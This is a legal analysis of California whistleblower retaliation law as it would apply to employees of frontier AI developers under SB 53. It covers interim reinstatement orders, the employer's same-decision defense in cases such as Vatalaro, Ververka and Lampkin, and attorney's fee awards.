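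Petitions by employees are also hard to find. The best-documented one came from Patricia Kears, a senior human resources analyst at Tri-City Mental Health Authority. In November 2022, Kears told its governing board that it was breaking state payroll law by deducting sign-on bonuses from departing employees' final pay. In February 2023, Tri-City put her on paid leave while an outside lawyer investigated her for insubordination and unauthorized access to confidential personnel records.

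Kears asked the court for an order on 27 February 2023, and the next day the court granted part of her request as a temporary restraining order. On 23 March, after reading sworn statements from both sides, Sirna refused the injunction and cancelled the temporary order in a tentative ruling, which a California judge issues before the hearing and can still change.

The court in *Sirna* found no controlling decision on the meaning of "reasonable cause" in section 1102.62, so it derived a definition from *Lawson*. The employee has to prove, by the same standard as at trial, that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. Kears did not show reasonable cause. The memo she offered as a written admission concerned the inquiry into her own complaints, not the one into her conduct. She also failed the ordinary test for an injunction, partly because Tri-City was still paying her salary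 and damages could make up any later loss.

Under this definition, the employee can get an order without showing that the employer's same-decision defense will probably fail. In Lawson's case, a judge could well have found reasonable cause from the timing of the improvement plan alone. But two trial judges ruled for PPG on the whole case, so a request under the ordinary test would probably have failed.

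The definition is still stricter than the words seem to require, because someone can have reasonable cause to believe something without being able to prove it more likely than not. Section 1102.5 uses the same phrase for the employee's own belief that the employer broke the law, and that belief can turn out to be wrong. Sirna in effect made Kears prove in written filings, within a month, the point she would later have to prove to a jury. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a lawyer for an AI employee can argue for a lower standard.

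The employer can argue that a strong same-decision defense is relevant to whether there is reasonable cause to believe that "a violation has occurred". The employee can respond that this defense belongs at trial, and that a judge who weighed it fully at the outset would in effect be applying the likelihood-of-success test again.

### Section 1107.1(h) and (i), clause by clause

SB 53 has its own version of these rules, so a covered employee can ask for an order without a section 1102.5 claim, but needs a civil action or administrative proceeding under section 1107.1. Only the covered employee can petition under subdivision (h) of that section. Whether the Labor Commissioner can use the separate power in section 98.7 depends on whether the office has jurisdiction over SB 53 complaints.

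The petition goes to the superior court in a county where the alleged violation occurred, or where "the person resides or transacts business". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, takes this to include the county where the employee lives. But the next clause, as printed by FindLaw, requires the petitioner to serve notice on "the person", who is therefore almost certainly the developer. An engineer working remotely could still file in their home county if the developer does business there.

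The court can grant temporary relief only once the developer has notice of the petition. The clause does not set a notice period, and Kears got her temporary order within a day of requesting it.

The judge may then grant the relief that the court "deems just and proper", and in deciding must consider both the direct harm to the employee and the chilling effect on other covered employees. Section 1102.62 refers more broadly to "other employees". The narrower group may be small at an AI company, which could help the employee. If twelve people handle critical safety incidents, the other eleven will know what happened to the one who reported.

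Some survey evidence supports the assumption behind this clause. *How California can Lead on Retaliation Reforms to Dismantle Workplace Inequality* (Gebreselassie, Mehta and Tung, 2022), a National Employment Law Project report, uses a YouGov survey of 1,000 California workers. Of the 179 who had experienced a violation at work and told nobody, 96 said fear of retaliation was part of the reason. The survey covers all industries and relies on workers' own accounts of their motives. Statements from colleagues would be better evidence for a petitioner, but anyone who signs one is identified to the same employer.

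The court then issues "appropriate injunctive relief" on a showing of reasonable cause. SB 53 copies that sentence from section 1102.62, so *Kears* is the natural starting point for interpreting it, but the stakes of the definition are slightly different under SB 53. When the report concerns a catastrophic danger, a judge will have to form a rough view of a technical risk from competing sworn statements within weeks.

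Unless the judge sets a time for it to end, a temporary order stays in force until "an administrative or judicial determination or citation" is issued or until the review of a citation ends, whichever is later. A review can take place only if the Labor Commissioner has cited the developer, who then has 30 days to request a hearing, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022).

How long a temporary order lasts is less clear in an ordinary lawsuit. "Judicial determination" most naturally means the final judgment, but the next sentence allows a "preliminary or permanent injunction" to follow, and a preliminary injunction serves no purpose after judgment. A developer could therefore argue that the temporary order ends at the preliminary injunction hearing, where the employee must persuade the judge again. The employee's lawyer can avoid this dispute by asking the judge to set an end date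 in the order.

The developer can discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct without the judge's permission. If it dismisses the employee again, the employee has to go back to court and argue that the new reason is connected to the old dispute.

Subdivision (i) keeps the order in force during an appeal, which matters most for reinstatement. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires a party to do something new, such as take back an employee, but usually not one that only forbids something. Subdivision (i) overrides section 916 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which creates the automatic suspension. A developer might still ask the appeals court for a discretionary suspension, but the words "shall not be stayed pending appeal" seem to rule that out too.

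### "Just and proper" against "shall be issued"

Subdivision (h) lets the judge grant whatever temporary relief the court "deems just and proper", but it also provides that appropriate relief "shall be issued" once the employee shows reasonable cause. Commentators have described the rule both ways. Goodwin told employers that a court "must" grant relief on that showing, while Luskin wrote that an injunction "can be issued".

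Each reading leaves some words without a purpose. If the judge must always grant an order once there is reasonable cause, the judge has no reason to weigh the chilling effect when deciding "whether" relief is just and proper. "Shall" has no more force than "may" if the judge can refuse despite reasonable cause.

California's farm-labor statute has nearly the same phrases, and the drafters of SB 306 may have borrowed them. It applies each phrase at a separate stage. When an employer's or union's conduct would interfere with workers' free choice of a bargaining representative, temporary relief "shall issue" on reasonable cause, but it lasts only until the election or for 30 days, whichever comes first. After that, a court may grant a preliminary injunction if it is just and proper. SB 306 and SB 53 also make relief mandatory but have no 30-day limit, so a mandatory order could last for years.

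The April 2017 draft of SB 306 supports the employee. In the Labor Commissioner's part of the bill, the command applied only to employees whose employer had punished them for raising a retaliation claim. The drafters left that limit out of section 1102.62, which suggests they meant the command to cover every employee who petitions under that section.

A developer would probably cite *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a US Supreme Court case about the federal labor board's requests for temporary orders. The federal statute there also allows relief that a court deems "just and proper", and the justices held that those words did not displace the traditional test for an injunction. However, the decision interprets federal law, and lower courts had added the "reasonable cause" standard to that part of the federal statute, whereas California's statute includes the standard in its text.

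The most convincing solution relies on the word "appropriate". A judge who finds reasonable cause would have to order something, but would decide what relief is just and proper. The judge would then consider the chilling effect in deciding whether continued pay is enough or the employee should return to work. This reading gives every phrase a function and fits SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally. Sirna did not have to settle the point because Kears failed to show reasonable cause, though the ruling describes the clause as operating to "allow" relief, which leans toward discretion.

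### What an order could contain at an AI company

Section 1107.1 does not list the orders a court may issue. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not spelling out back pay or the restoration of benefits, and for leaving permanent relief undefined. The misconduct exception suggests that a temporary order can forbid a dismissal, since otherwise there would be no need to preserve the developer's freedom to dismiss someone for unrelated conduct. Fisher Phillips' *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law* (2017), written for employers, likewise assumed that an order under SB 306 would put the employee back to work.

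An engineer at an AI company might ask for any of these:

- a return to the same job, under a manager other than the one who ordered the punishment
- full pay, benefits and vesting of shares, with or without a return to the office
- restored access to the models, test results and internal documents that the job requires
- a ban on enforcing a confidentiality clause against protected disclosures
- a ban on threats or further punishment, for the engineer and for colleagues

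The last item has a federal precedent. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Stipulated Preliminary Injunction*, agreed with the owners of the restaurant business Taqueria Garibaldi, forbids them to fire or threaten any employee for speaking to the department, or because they think the employee has done so. Such an order places almost no burden on an honest employer, so a judge reluctant to order reinstatement might grant it readily.

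Access to models is likely to cause the hardest dispute. A safety engineer may have worked with the weights of an unreleased model, and the developer could argue that someone in open conflict with the company is a security risk. SB 53 defines theft of weights that causes injury or loss as a critical safety incident. A large developer could add that its published safety framework restricts who can access the weights, and that breaking the framework could expose it to a civil penalty.

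A judge should take that seriously, but the employee has good replies. The company trusted the same person with the same access before the report, so it would need to explain what else had changed. An engineer can also run safety tests through a monitored interface that logs every query, without being able to copy the weights. An order that restored the engineer's previous duties, under security rules that apply to everyone on the team, would leave the framework intact.

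A developer would probably offer paid leave as a compromise, which keeps the engineer on salary but away from its systems. Sirna, following earlier California decisions, held that paid leave can itself be an adverse action because it removes the employee from the job. As a temporary remedy, it is still far better than dismissal. But an engineer who spends a long lawsuit at home falls behind in a field that changes every few months, and later back pay would not restore the lost experience. The engineer could therefore argue irreparable harm more easily than a dismissed store manager could, which could help even under the ordinary test. The engineer's absence would also remind the rest of the safety team of the risk of reporting.

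Document handling will probably produce the most arguments about "unrelated" conduct. Tri-City accused Kears of mishandling confidential records, and an AI developer could easily make a similar accusation, because an employee who reports a danger often has to gather evidence of it. Sending a few test reports to the Attorney General is closely related to the claim, while copying model weights to a personal drive is much easier to call unrelated, since the employee hardly needs the weights to report the danger. Many cases will fall between these, such as that of an engineer who saved hundreds of internal messages and sent only ten.

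### Doubts about the remedy

Fisher Phillips complained that an employer might have to keep an employee for the two or three years a case can take, on a lower burden than any other injunction requires, and that the chilling effect is a factor that only favors the employee. That is true of the factor, but it is also the purpose of the clause. The complaint about time is stronger, because a mandatory order with no fixed end would be very hard on an employer that later won. A judge can limit the harm by setting an end date or reviewing the order as evidence comes in. *Kears* also suggests that judges will not treat reasonable cause as a formality.

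Worker advocates have the opposite worry. Gebreselassie and colleagues praise the reasonable-cause standard, but they object that no California retaliation law gives workers money soon after the employer retaliates, when they need it most. They cite a review of the state's workplace safety program for the 2019 fiscal year, in which the Labor Commissioner's staff took an average of 582 days to complete an investigation. They propose a state fund that would pay workers a one-time sum. A reinstatement order restores a worker's income, but only if the worker can find a lawyer and prepare a petition within days of losing the job. Highly paid AI engineers are more able to do this than most of the workers in the survey.

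Luskin expects the vague remedies in SB 53 to lead to long and expensive litigation. The trial-court ruling in *Kears* gives some support to that view, because the judge still had to work out the basic threshold without guidance from a higher court five years after SB 306 took effect.

The plaintiffs' law firm Greene Broillet (2020) presents early relief as an answer to the years of litigation that discourage employees from speaking up, and notes that colleagues have often seen the same wrongdoing. Few employees seem to have sought early relief, and any explanation is a guess. Many people do not want to return to a manager who fired them. A lawyer who takes a share of the damages earns nothing directly from an order, and an early defeat like Kears's can weaken the employee's position in settlement talks. A safety researcher who believes a model is dangerous may have a stronger reason than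 most to go back, because the job is also the best place to watch what the company does next.

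## How an employer proves it would have acted anyway, in decisions since 2022

An employee who returns to work under a temporary court order can still lose the case and the job. Even after the employee shows that the report played a part in the punishment, the employer wins if it proves that it would have made the same decision without the report. Section 1107.1(g) contains this same-decision defense, and the decisions since *Lawson* are the best guide to how an AI developer would use it.

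### "Would have" and "could have"

The defense depends on what this employer would have done if the employee had never made the report. The company, the employee and the personnel file are otherwise taken as they were on the day of the decision.

A good reason for dismissal doesn't prove that the employer would have acted anyway, because employers put up with many things they could punish. Suppose an engineer misses two deadlines, and company policy allows dismissal for that. If six colleagues missed as many and kept their jobs, the company could have dismissed the engineer for the missed deadlines but probably wouldn't have.

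Discrimination law already drew this distinction. In the California Supreme Court's *Harris v. Santa Monica* (2013), Justice Goodwin Liu adopted a line from an earlier federal case that proof a decision "would have been justified" is not proof that it "would have been made". The employer has to show what it would have done at the time, and it cannot rely on a reason that did not motivate it then. By that logic, a company that finds a policy breach on an engineer's returned laptop after dismissing them cannot use the breach for this defense.

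Wynona Harris drove a city bus in Santa Monica. During her first months she had two accidents that the city called preventable, and twice she failed to give an hour's warning that she would miss the start of a shift. On 12 May 2005 she told a supervisor that she was pregnant. She said the supervisor reacted with displeasure. Her last day was 18 May.

After the second missed shift, a manager, Bob Ayer, reviewed Harris's whole file and told the assistant director that she was not meeting the city's standards. If he did so before 12 May, as the order of events in the opinion suggests, he could not have been reacting to the pregnancy. Harris could answer that her supervisor had told her she was doing a good job, and that the city's own guidelines described one or two late reports or missed shifts a year as normal. On 16 May the supervisor received a list of probationary drivers who were not meeting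 standards, which included Harris. How the city treated the other drivers on that list would be good evidence of what it would have done with her.

The trial judge refused to tell the jury about the same-decision defense, and the jury awarded Harris $177,905. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the jury should have been told about the defense. But it also held that the defense only partly protects an employer under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's discrimination statute. An employer that proves the defense does not have to pay damages or back pay, or reinstate the employee, since an employee who would have lost the job anyway should not end up better off. A judge may still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop, and make it pay the employee's legal fees.

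Liu's main reason was that the statute expressly aims to prevent and deter discrimination as well as to compensate for it. A bias that made no difference to one dismissal may decide the next. He also pointed out that a bad motive can be enough to cause a decision even when a lawful reason would have been enough too. In a whistleblower case, a manager may be angry enough about an engineer's report to dismiss the engineer for that alone, and the company can still succeed in the defense if it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for a lawful reason.

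### *Vatalaro*: the employee's own emails

In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that an employer had met the higher standard without a trial. The county promoted Cynthia Vatalaro in 2015, subject to six months' probation. Before and after she started, she complained that her new duties were too junior for the grade. Her supervisor, Mindy Yamasaki, recommended ending the probation because Vatalaro had been "insubordinate, disrespectful, and dishonest". When the county returned her to her old grade, she refused the position and sued.

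Both sides and the trial judge used the old three-stage test. The appeals court explained that this test is flawed because it lets an employer win by pointing to one legitimate reason "even if several illegitimate reasons principally motivated its decision". The court asked for new arguments under section 1102.6 but still ruled for the county.

The county's evidence began with Yamasaki's memo, which described specific incidents. Vatalaro had called meetings a waste of time and had declined one because she wanted to make "valuable use" of her time. Several of these incidents were in her own emails. One email had the subject line "Dear Fran", apparently a reference to a former county employee who had a poor reputation as a manager. Yamasaki and a more senior manager also testified that they had coached Vatalaro, and she did not dispute it.

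Vatalaro's objections failed because they did not address the county's actual reasons. The court accepted her argument that she was competent, but the county had complained about her conduct, not the quality of her work. She said nobody had ever disciplined her, but her evidence showed only that nobody had done so in writing. She accused the supervisors of relying on complaints they had not checked, but Yamasaki had relied mainly on her own dealings with Vatalaro. Vatalaro never seriously contested the incidents. The court concluded that any reasonable jury would have to find it "highly probable" that the county would have acted the same way.

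Employers' lawyers will cite the case often, but it was easier to decide because the facts were undisputed and the complaint was weak. When asked under oath whether her job description broke civil service rules, Vatalaro said she didn't know. The court never decided whether she had made a protected disclosure. An employer also has less reason to retaliate over a grievance about job grades than over a report that the company has hidden a dangerous test result.

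Vatalaro argued that the county had really punished her for not being a "potted plant", meaning for continuing to object. The court rightly rejected this as a misdescription of the memo. In another case, insubordination and continued objection could be hard to separate. If a manager calls an engineer insubordinate for raising the same danger at four meetings in a row, the insubordination consists of the reports.

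An employer's win can be reversed on appeal if the trial court used the wrong test. In *Scheer v. Regents of the University of California* (2022), the Court of Appeal reversed a ruling for the university because the trial judge had not applied the *Lawson* standard, according to *Physician's Whistleblower Claims to Proceed Against UCLA*, a note by the plaintiffs' law firm BAM Law.

### *Ververka*: a contributing factor and no relief

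Donald Ververka ran a state home for veterans in Yountville. He told his superiors and an independent state agency about safety problems there, including broken elevators and a lack of heating and air conditioning. In May 2017 he repeated many of these concerns to the head of the California Department of Veterans Affairs (CalVet). A few days later CalVet's undersecretary, Russell Atterberry, called the Governor's Office to recommend removing Ververka, and the office removed him the next day.

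Atterberry said the reason was bad management. By his account, Ververka failed to plan ahead and so had to sign expensive emergency repair contracts, came unprepared to meetings about a major project, and neglected paperwork the home needed for federal funding. According to the California Court of Appeal in *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), the jury found that some of Ververka's reports were protected and that they contributed to CalVet's recommendation. But it also found that CalVet had proved, under the higher standard required for its defense, that Atterberry's complaints about management would have led it to recommend Ververka's removal then even without the reports.

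A dismissal within a few days of a report is about as suggestive as timing gets, and it probably helped Ververka at the first step, but he lost at the second because the jury found that CalVet would have acted anyway. The case offers little guidance on how much evidence an employer needs, because Ververka did not challenge that finding on appeal. He argued instead that he should still receive his legal fees and a declaration that CalVet had broken the law, as Harris could have.

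The appeals court refused, for several reasons. In *Harris*, the Supreme Court had to work out a rule from the discrimination statute's purposes because the statute did not deal with mixed motives. Section 1102.6 already supplies the rule for whistleblowers, and *Lawson* called it a complete set of instructions. The section applies to a "civil action" without excepting any kind of relief, and California law defines that term to include a request for a declaration. It also calls the employer's action "alleged" at both steps, which the court took as a sign that proving a contributing factor does not by itself prove a violation.

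The court also worried that a contributing factor can be so minor that, if one alone established a violation, an employer could be liable for stray remarks. *Harris*, decided under a different statute, had avoided this problem by requiring discrimination to be a "substantial" factor.

| | Discrimination, under *Harris* | Whistleblowing, under section 1102.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee must prove | The unlawful motive was a substantial factor | The report was a contributing factor |
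| How firmly the employer must prove its defense | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence |
| What the employee can get if the employer succeeds | Possibly a declaration, an injunction and legal fees | Nothing |

### The argument against *Ververka*

Section 1102.6 places a burden of proof on the employer but does not specify what happens when the employer meets it. The rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act provide that "relief may not be ordered" if the employer makes the same showing. Ververka argued that California's lawmakers knew that act when they wrote section 1102.6 in 2003 and chose to leave the sentence out. The court answered that the legislative papers did not clearly support him. According to one of them, the bill's sponsor said the defense came from federal law, including Sarbanes-Oxley, and an employer who makes the showing "may nevertheless prevail". This is fairly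 good evidence that lawmakers expected the employer to win outright.

The case against the ruling is stronger on policy. The court was concerned about stray remarks, but a jury that finds a report was a contributing factor does not say how much it contributed. The verdict would be the same whether Atterberry gave Ververka's reports a passing thought or a great deal of weight. A judge could have addressed the concern about trivial influence by granting a declaration only where the report was a substantial factor, as in *Harris*. Under the ruling, an employee whose employer retaliated but also had sufficient legitimate reasons gets no finding against the employer that they can use.

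*Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025) was a dispute over a sheriff's deputy's legal fees after a similar verdict. The deputy, D'Andre Lampkin, argued that *Ververka* contradicted *Lawson* by requiring the employee to disprove the employer's defense. A different panel of the California Court of Appeal disagreed. It said the *Ververka* panel had only suggested that the Legislature included the defense to limit liability to cases with a clear causal link between the report and the punishment.

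Lampkin also argued that section 1102.6 does not state the effect of the defense, just as the discrimination statute does not address mixed motives, so judges should fill the gap in the same way. The panel drew the opposite conclusion. If a complete set of instructions includes a defense without limiting it, the natural inference is that the defense has no limit.

In September 2025 the California Supreme Court declined to hear Lampkin's appeal. Justices Kruger, who wrote *Lawson*, and Evans voted to take it, two short of the four votes needed. The refusal does not endorse the ruling. For now, the two published decisions bind every trial judge in the state. Only the Supreme Court or the Legislature can settle the question permanently.

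An AI employee could try to distinguish section 1107.1 because it requires a judge considering a temporary order to take into account the chilling effect on other covered employees, which resembles the deterrent purpose that mattered in *Harris*. The developer has a good answer, since that clause covers only temporary orders and the Legislature passed SB 53 after both appeals decisions without changing the words the courts had interpreted. A narrower argument seems more promising. Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts and policies that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and the reasons for one dismissal don't affect whether such a contract is lawful. An engineer who loses over the dismissal might still ask the court to declare the gag clause invalid.

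### The evidence that decides the question

Documents written before the employee's report are the strongest evidence, because nobody could have written them in response to it. They need to show what the employer was going to do, not only that it was unhappy with the employee. PPG could prove that Wallen Lawson's scores and sales were poor before he complained about the paint scheme, but a jury still found against the company in May 2025. PPG had kept him on through eight missed monthly targets. A dated draft of the dismissal letter would have helped the company more than another year of bad scores.

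Vatalaro's case shows that an employer's evidence can be persuasive even when it dates from after the employee's first complaint. She had begun complaining before she started the new job, so nearly all of the county's evidence came later. It was persuasive because most of it, including emails she wrote herself, did not depend on her supervisor's honesty, whereas a manager can slant an evaluation.

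In *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, Borkenheim (2025) advises employers to document their reasons for any action that an employee could see as adverse, especially when the employee might bring a whistleblower claim. This is sensible if the company keeps such records for everyone. But if it starts a file on an employee the day after they make a report, when their work had drawn no comment for the previous three years, the file is more useful to the employee than to the company.

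The closest available test of whether an employer would have acted anyway is how it treated an employee with the same record who reported nothing. If it dismissed that person too, its account becomes much more believable. If it gave that person a warning, it has to explain the difference. The two employees should be of similar rank, have done similar things and, if possible, have had the same decision-maker. A safety team of ten may have nobody suitable for comparison, and the uncertainty then hurts the developer, which has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

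What the decision-makers knew matters at both steps. Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* quotes a California appeals decision from 2000 that calls evidence of the employer's awareness "essential" to showing a causal link. If nobody involved knew of the report, the employee normally fails at the first step and the employer doesn't need the defense. At the second step, it can help the employer if only some of those involved knew. For example, if a committee ranks staff for layoffs before any member hears of a report, and a manager who has heard of it later signs the letters, the earlier ranking is good evidence of what would have happened without the report.

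It helps an employer much less that the person who approved a decision didn't know about the whistleblowing if someone who did know arranged it. The Governor's Office removed Ververka, but the jury's questions concerned CalVet's recommendation. If an AI company's chief executive approves a dismissal on a research director's advice, the jury will probably examine the director's role.

Public employers won on this defense in *Vatalaro*, *Ververka* and *Lampkin*, while PPG, a private company, lost. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but public agencies tend to have formal probation rules and written recommendations, whereas a fast-growing AI company may decide who leaves in a few calls and chat messages.

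### When the reason is a leak

AI developers guard their research closely, so an employee who gives information to an outside body is likely to be accused of leaking. Suppose an engineer sends the Attorney General internal test results that show a catastrophic risk, and the company dismisses the engineer for breaching a confidentiality agreement. Even if the company is sincere about its reason, it can't show that it would have dismissed the engineer without the protected disclosure, because the breach and the disclosure were the same act.

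In a similar case, Karl Zirpel was vice president of operations at Alki David Productions, which was converting a theater for hologram shows in September 2017, according to LCW's *Employee Wins $7M On Claims That He Was Fired For Reporting Code* (2023). The head of the company fired him for allegedly disclosing information about working conditions and about what he reasonably believed were breaches of safety standards. Proskauer's *Zirpel v. Alki David Prods., Inc., 93 Cal. App. 5th 563 (2023)* (2023) reports that a jury awarded him about $7 million and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment. An employer that fires someone for a disclosure has no independent reason for the firing if the law protected that disclosure.

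If the same engineer had also sent a friend at a rival company the plans for an unreleased product, that leak would be independent of the report and SB 53 would not protect it. The developer would have to show that it dismisses people for such leaks, most obviously by how it treated earlier leakers who had reported nothing. The case is harder if an engineer sends one set of test results to the Attorney General and to a journalist on the same afternoon. Only the disclosure to the Attorney General is protected, so the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer for the other one alone. Internal messages complaining about "going to the regulators" would make that difficult.

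Sometimes a company finds misconduct only because of the report. A developer might learn that an employee has written to the Attorney General, search that person's accounts, and find that they once copied code to a private laptop. The copying is a real breach and has nothing to do with the report. But under a literal reading of the statute, the defense fails, because the company must show that it would have dismissed the employee even if they had not engaged in protected activity, and without the report it would not have searched. The company would argue that "independent" describes the reason for the dismissal, not how the company discovered it, and that a report should not give anyone immunity for earlier misconduct. None of these decisions settles the point. A company that runs the same searches on all staff with access to model weights could avoid the problem by showing that a routine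 check would soon have found the copying.

### Reorganizations, lost access and poor performance

Developers sometimes merge or close safety teams. A company can often prove that it would have reorganized regardless, but it must also show that the engineer would have been among those who left, because the question concerns the action against this employee. In the earlier example of forty layoffs, a list that predated the report and included the engineer would be close to decisive. Without one, the jury would want to know who chose the names, by what criteria, and whether the company soon hired someone for the same work. If the company closed the team because the team kept raising alarms, the reorganization was a response to those reports and not independent of them.

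A rule that applies automatically is easier to defend than a judgment about one person. In *Ryan v. County of Los Angeles* (2025, FindLaw), a surgeon lost his job after his hospital staff privileges lapsed. The Court of Appeal upheld a pretrial ruling for the county on his section 1102.5 claim over the termination. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the loss of security clearance for model weights, but the developer usually decides who gets that clearance. If a manager withdrew it because of the employee's report, the developer cannot treat the missing clearance as a separate reason for the firing, and the dispute shifts to the decision to withdraw it.

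Poor performance is the hardest reason to judge from outside. Research output is uneven, and the manager who grades it may be the person whose decisions the engineer questioned. Ververka's case shows how easily a worker's report and the employer's complaint about performance can overlap. He reported broken equipment at the home, and his superiors blamed him for how he handled repairs. A safety engineer who reports that the company skipped its tests may likewise be told that running them was the engineer's own job. That can be a legitimate reason, since reporting a failure doesn't excuse someone who caused it. The company would have to show that it had identified the failure as the engineer's before the report, or that it held the others responsible to the same standard.

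A whistleblower's report can itself cause a decline in performance. An engineer may miss a deadline because of two days spent answering the Attorney General's questions, or because colleagues have stopped sharing data. Such a lapse gives the employer a weak independent reason for acting, but the engineer will need more than memory to prove the connection. Bad temper is more dangerous to the engineer's case. When Yamasaki told Vatalaro that she was distant and uncooperative, Vatalaro asked how she could be expected to react to a manager who had never wanted her. The judges treated her explanation as an admission of that behavior.

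## Damages, penalties and attorney's fees, 2020 to 2026

An employer that proves the same-decision defense owes the employee no damages. Until July 2025, it was unclear whether the employer still had to pay the employee's attorney's fees. The answer affects many employees who never reach a jury, because lawyers may refuse cases if they doubt they will be paid.

### The fee clause of 2020

Section 1102.5 had no fee clause until Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1947 in September 2020. Since 1 January 2021, courts have been able to award reasonable attorney's fees to "a plaintiff who brings a successful action" under that section. Section 1107.1(f) uses the same phrase. Before 2021, whistleblowers who won under section 1102.5 had to rely on another law to recover their fees. A note on JD Supra cites *Hawkins v. City of Los Angeles* (2019), in which hearing examiners sued over pressure to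 change their decisions. They recovered fees because the case had benefited the public by making hearings more impartial.

The fee clause is one-way, so an employee who loses does not have to pay the employer's lawyers. CalChamber and 46 other organizations wanted it to be two-way or removed. They argued that fees often far exceed what the employee wins, and that both sides should risk something by going to trial. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1947 (Kalra)* (2020), an analysis of the bill, staff answered that a two-way clause would deter employees with good claims, since something can always go wrong in a lawsuit. Staff also doubted that weak claims would multiply, because a lawyer who is paid only for winning has no reason to take them. They expected employers to offer larger settlements.

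The analysis suggested a compromise that would let an employer recover fees if the employee's case was "utterly meritless", but the final clause does not include it. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1947* (2020). The bill also gave employees a year instead of six months to complain to the Labor Commissioner. Newsom had vetoed a two-year deadline in 2019.

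SB 53's fee clause covers any "violation of this section", and section 1107.1 forbids more than retaliation. An engineer who loses a claim over a dismissal but persuades the court to strike down a gag clause could therefore ask for fees for the gag clause part of the case.

### Lampkin's $452,043.65

D'Andre Lampkin, a Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy, stopped to investigate a man in a car whom he suspected of soliciting a prostitute. The man, Michael Reddy, was a retired deputy having lunch with his girlfriend. According to Lampkin, Reddy showed a badge and hinted at friends in the department. Reddy said Lampkin made a crude remark and then threatened him. Lampkin told a supervisor about the stop, and Reddy complained to the department. Lampkin alleged that Reddy's friends then arranged for the department to suspend him, search his home and end his medical benefits.

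Lampkin sued in August 2017, asking for money. In February 2023 a jury found that he had made a protected report and that it contributed to the department's actions against him, but that the department would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It awarded him nothing. Lampkin then asked to add requests for an injunction and a declaration, and the judge refused. But she saw no reason to treat retaliation differently from discrimination, where the *Harris* decision allows fees after such a verdict. She declared Lampkin the prevailing party and awarded him $52,043.65 in costs, then $400,000 in fees in March 2024.

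The California Court of Appeal reversed both awards on 8 July 2025. On fees, the court relied mainly on the word "successful" in section 1102.5, which allows fees only for a successful action. Lampkin could not name a case in any field of law in which a plaintiff who obtained no relief had counted as successful. The discrimination statute in *Harris* instead let judges award fees at their discretion to the "prevailing party", so they could match the award to a partial victory.

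*Harris* was also an awkward case for Lampkin to rely on, because Lampkin was asking judges to apply a rule from discrimination cases to section 1102.6. The employee in *Harris* had asked the California Supreme Court to do the reverse and apply section 1102.6's clear-and-convincing standard to discrimination cases. The court refused because lawmakers who use different words in two statutes usually mean different things.

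Costs are the expenses of a lawsuit other than lawyers' fees, such as filing charges, and a separate statute entitles the prevailing party to recover them. The statute treats a defendant as the prevailing party when neither side obtains any relief, as happened in Lampkin's case. The county could therefore claim its trial costs from Lampkin, even though the jury had found that his report counted against him. The court also ordered him to pay the county's costs of the appeal.

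The judges conceded that allowing fees would serve the purposes of whistleblower law and would be "a rational policy choice", but they left that choice to the Legislature. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The ruling reads the word "successful" convincingly, but it ignores a practical problem that *Harris* had recognized. When employees sue, they usually cannot tell whether the employer would have acted anyway. They know of a hostile remark or suspicious timing, while the employer holds the rest of the evidence. An employee can therefore bring a sensible case, prove retaliation, and learn only from the jury's last answer that they will recover nothing.

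Unlike Lampkin's case, SB 53 raises the question of whether temporary relief alone can make an action successful. Suppose a court orders a developer to reinstate an engineer at the start of the case, the engineer works there for two years, and the jury then accepts the same-decision defense. The developer would cite *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction alone does not make someone a prevailing party under the federal civil rights fee statute. That decision does not control the meaning of "successful action" in a California law, and the engineer could say that two years of salary was exactly what the lawsuit sought. But the developer probably has the stronger argument, because the final verdict was for the employer.

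### What a lawyer has to weigh

Many employment lawyers work on contingency, so they take a share of what the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. A fee award makes smaller cases worth taking. After *Lampkin*, the client must also defeat the same-decision defense to get a fee award.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a lawyer thinks an engineer has a 70 percent chance of proving that a report contributed to the dismissal, and that the company would then have an even chance of proving its defense. The lawyer could hope for fees in 70 out of 100 such cases under the trial judge's view of the law, but in only 35 under the Court of Appeal's. The Court of Appeal's view lowers the expected fees in the same way in any case where the company has a plausible defense.

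The lawyer therefore has to investigate the employer's reasons before agreeing to sue, using information the client lawfully has, such as old reviews, the date of the layoff list, and how the company treated colleagues with similar records. Much of the other evidence emerges only after the case has begun. A highly paid researcher with large losses may still find a lawyer, since a third of a big award is a good fee. The rule is harder on a junior safety analyst, and on an engineer who lost little income because they found a better-paid job within a month.

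An employee who wins at trial may not recover the full attorney's fee, because judges can cut bills they find excessive. In *Cash v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), the Court of Appeal approved a 30 percent cut to a winning plaintiff's entire bill, partly for "unreasonable padding", according to Proskauer (2025). The California Supreme Court (2026) has agreed to decide whether such cuts require closer scrutiny on appeal, and the case was still pending on 17 July 2026.

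A flawed verdict form can undo an employee's awards. In *Wallace v. Karssli Corp* (2026), the employee had won $90,000 in damages, $173,750 in fees and $19,521 in costs under section 1102.5, but the verdict form had never asked the jury whether he reasonably believed that his employer had broken the law. The California Court of Appeal reversed all three awards and left the trial judge to decide whether to hold a new trial.

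There are more ways to make that mistake in a claim under section 1107.1. Unless the parties agree on the facts, the jury may have to decide whether the defendant is a frontier developer, whether the plaintiff is a covered employee, whether the report went to a permitted recipient, and whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. The employee's lawyer will want a separate question on the verdict form for each disputed point.

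### The missing damages clause

Section 1107.1 provides for a "civil action" and for the winner's attorney's fees, but it does not expressly authorize damages. The omission looks like a side effect of where the drafters put the new section.

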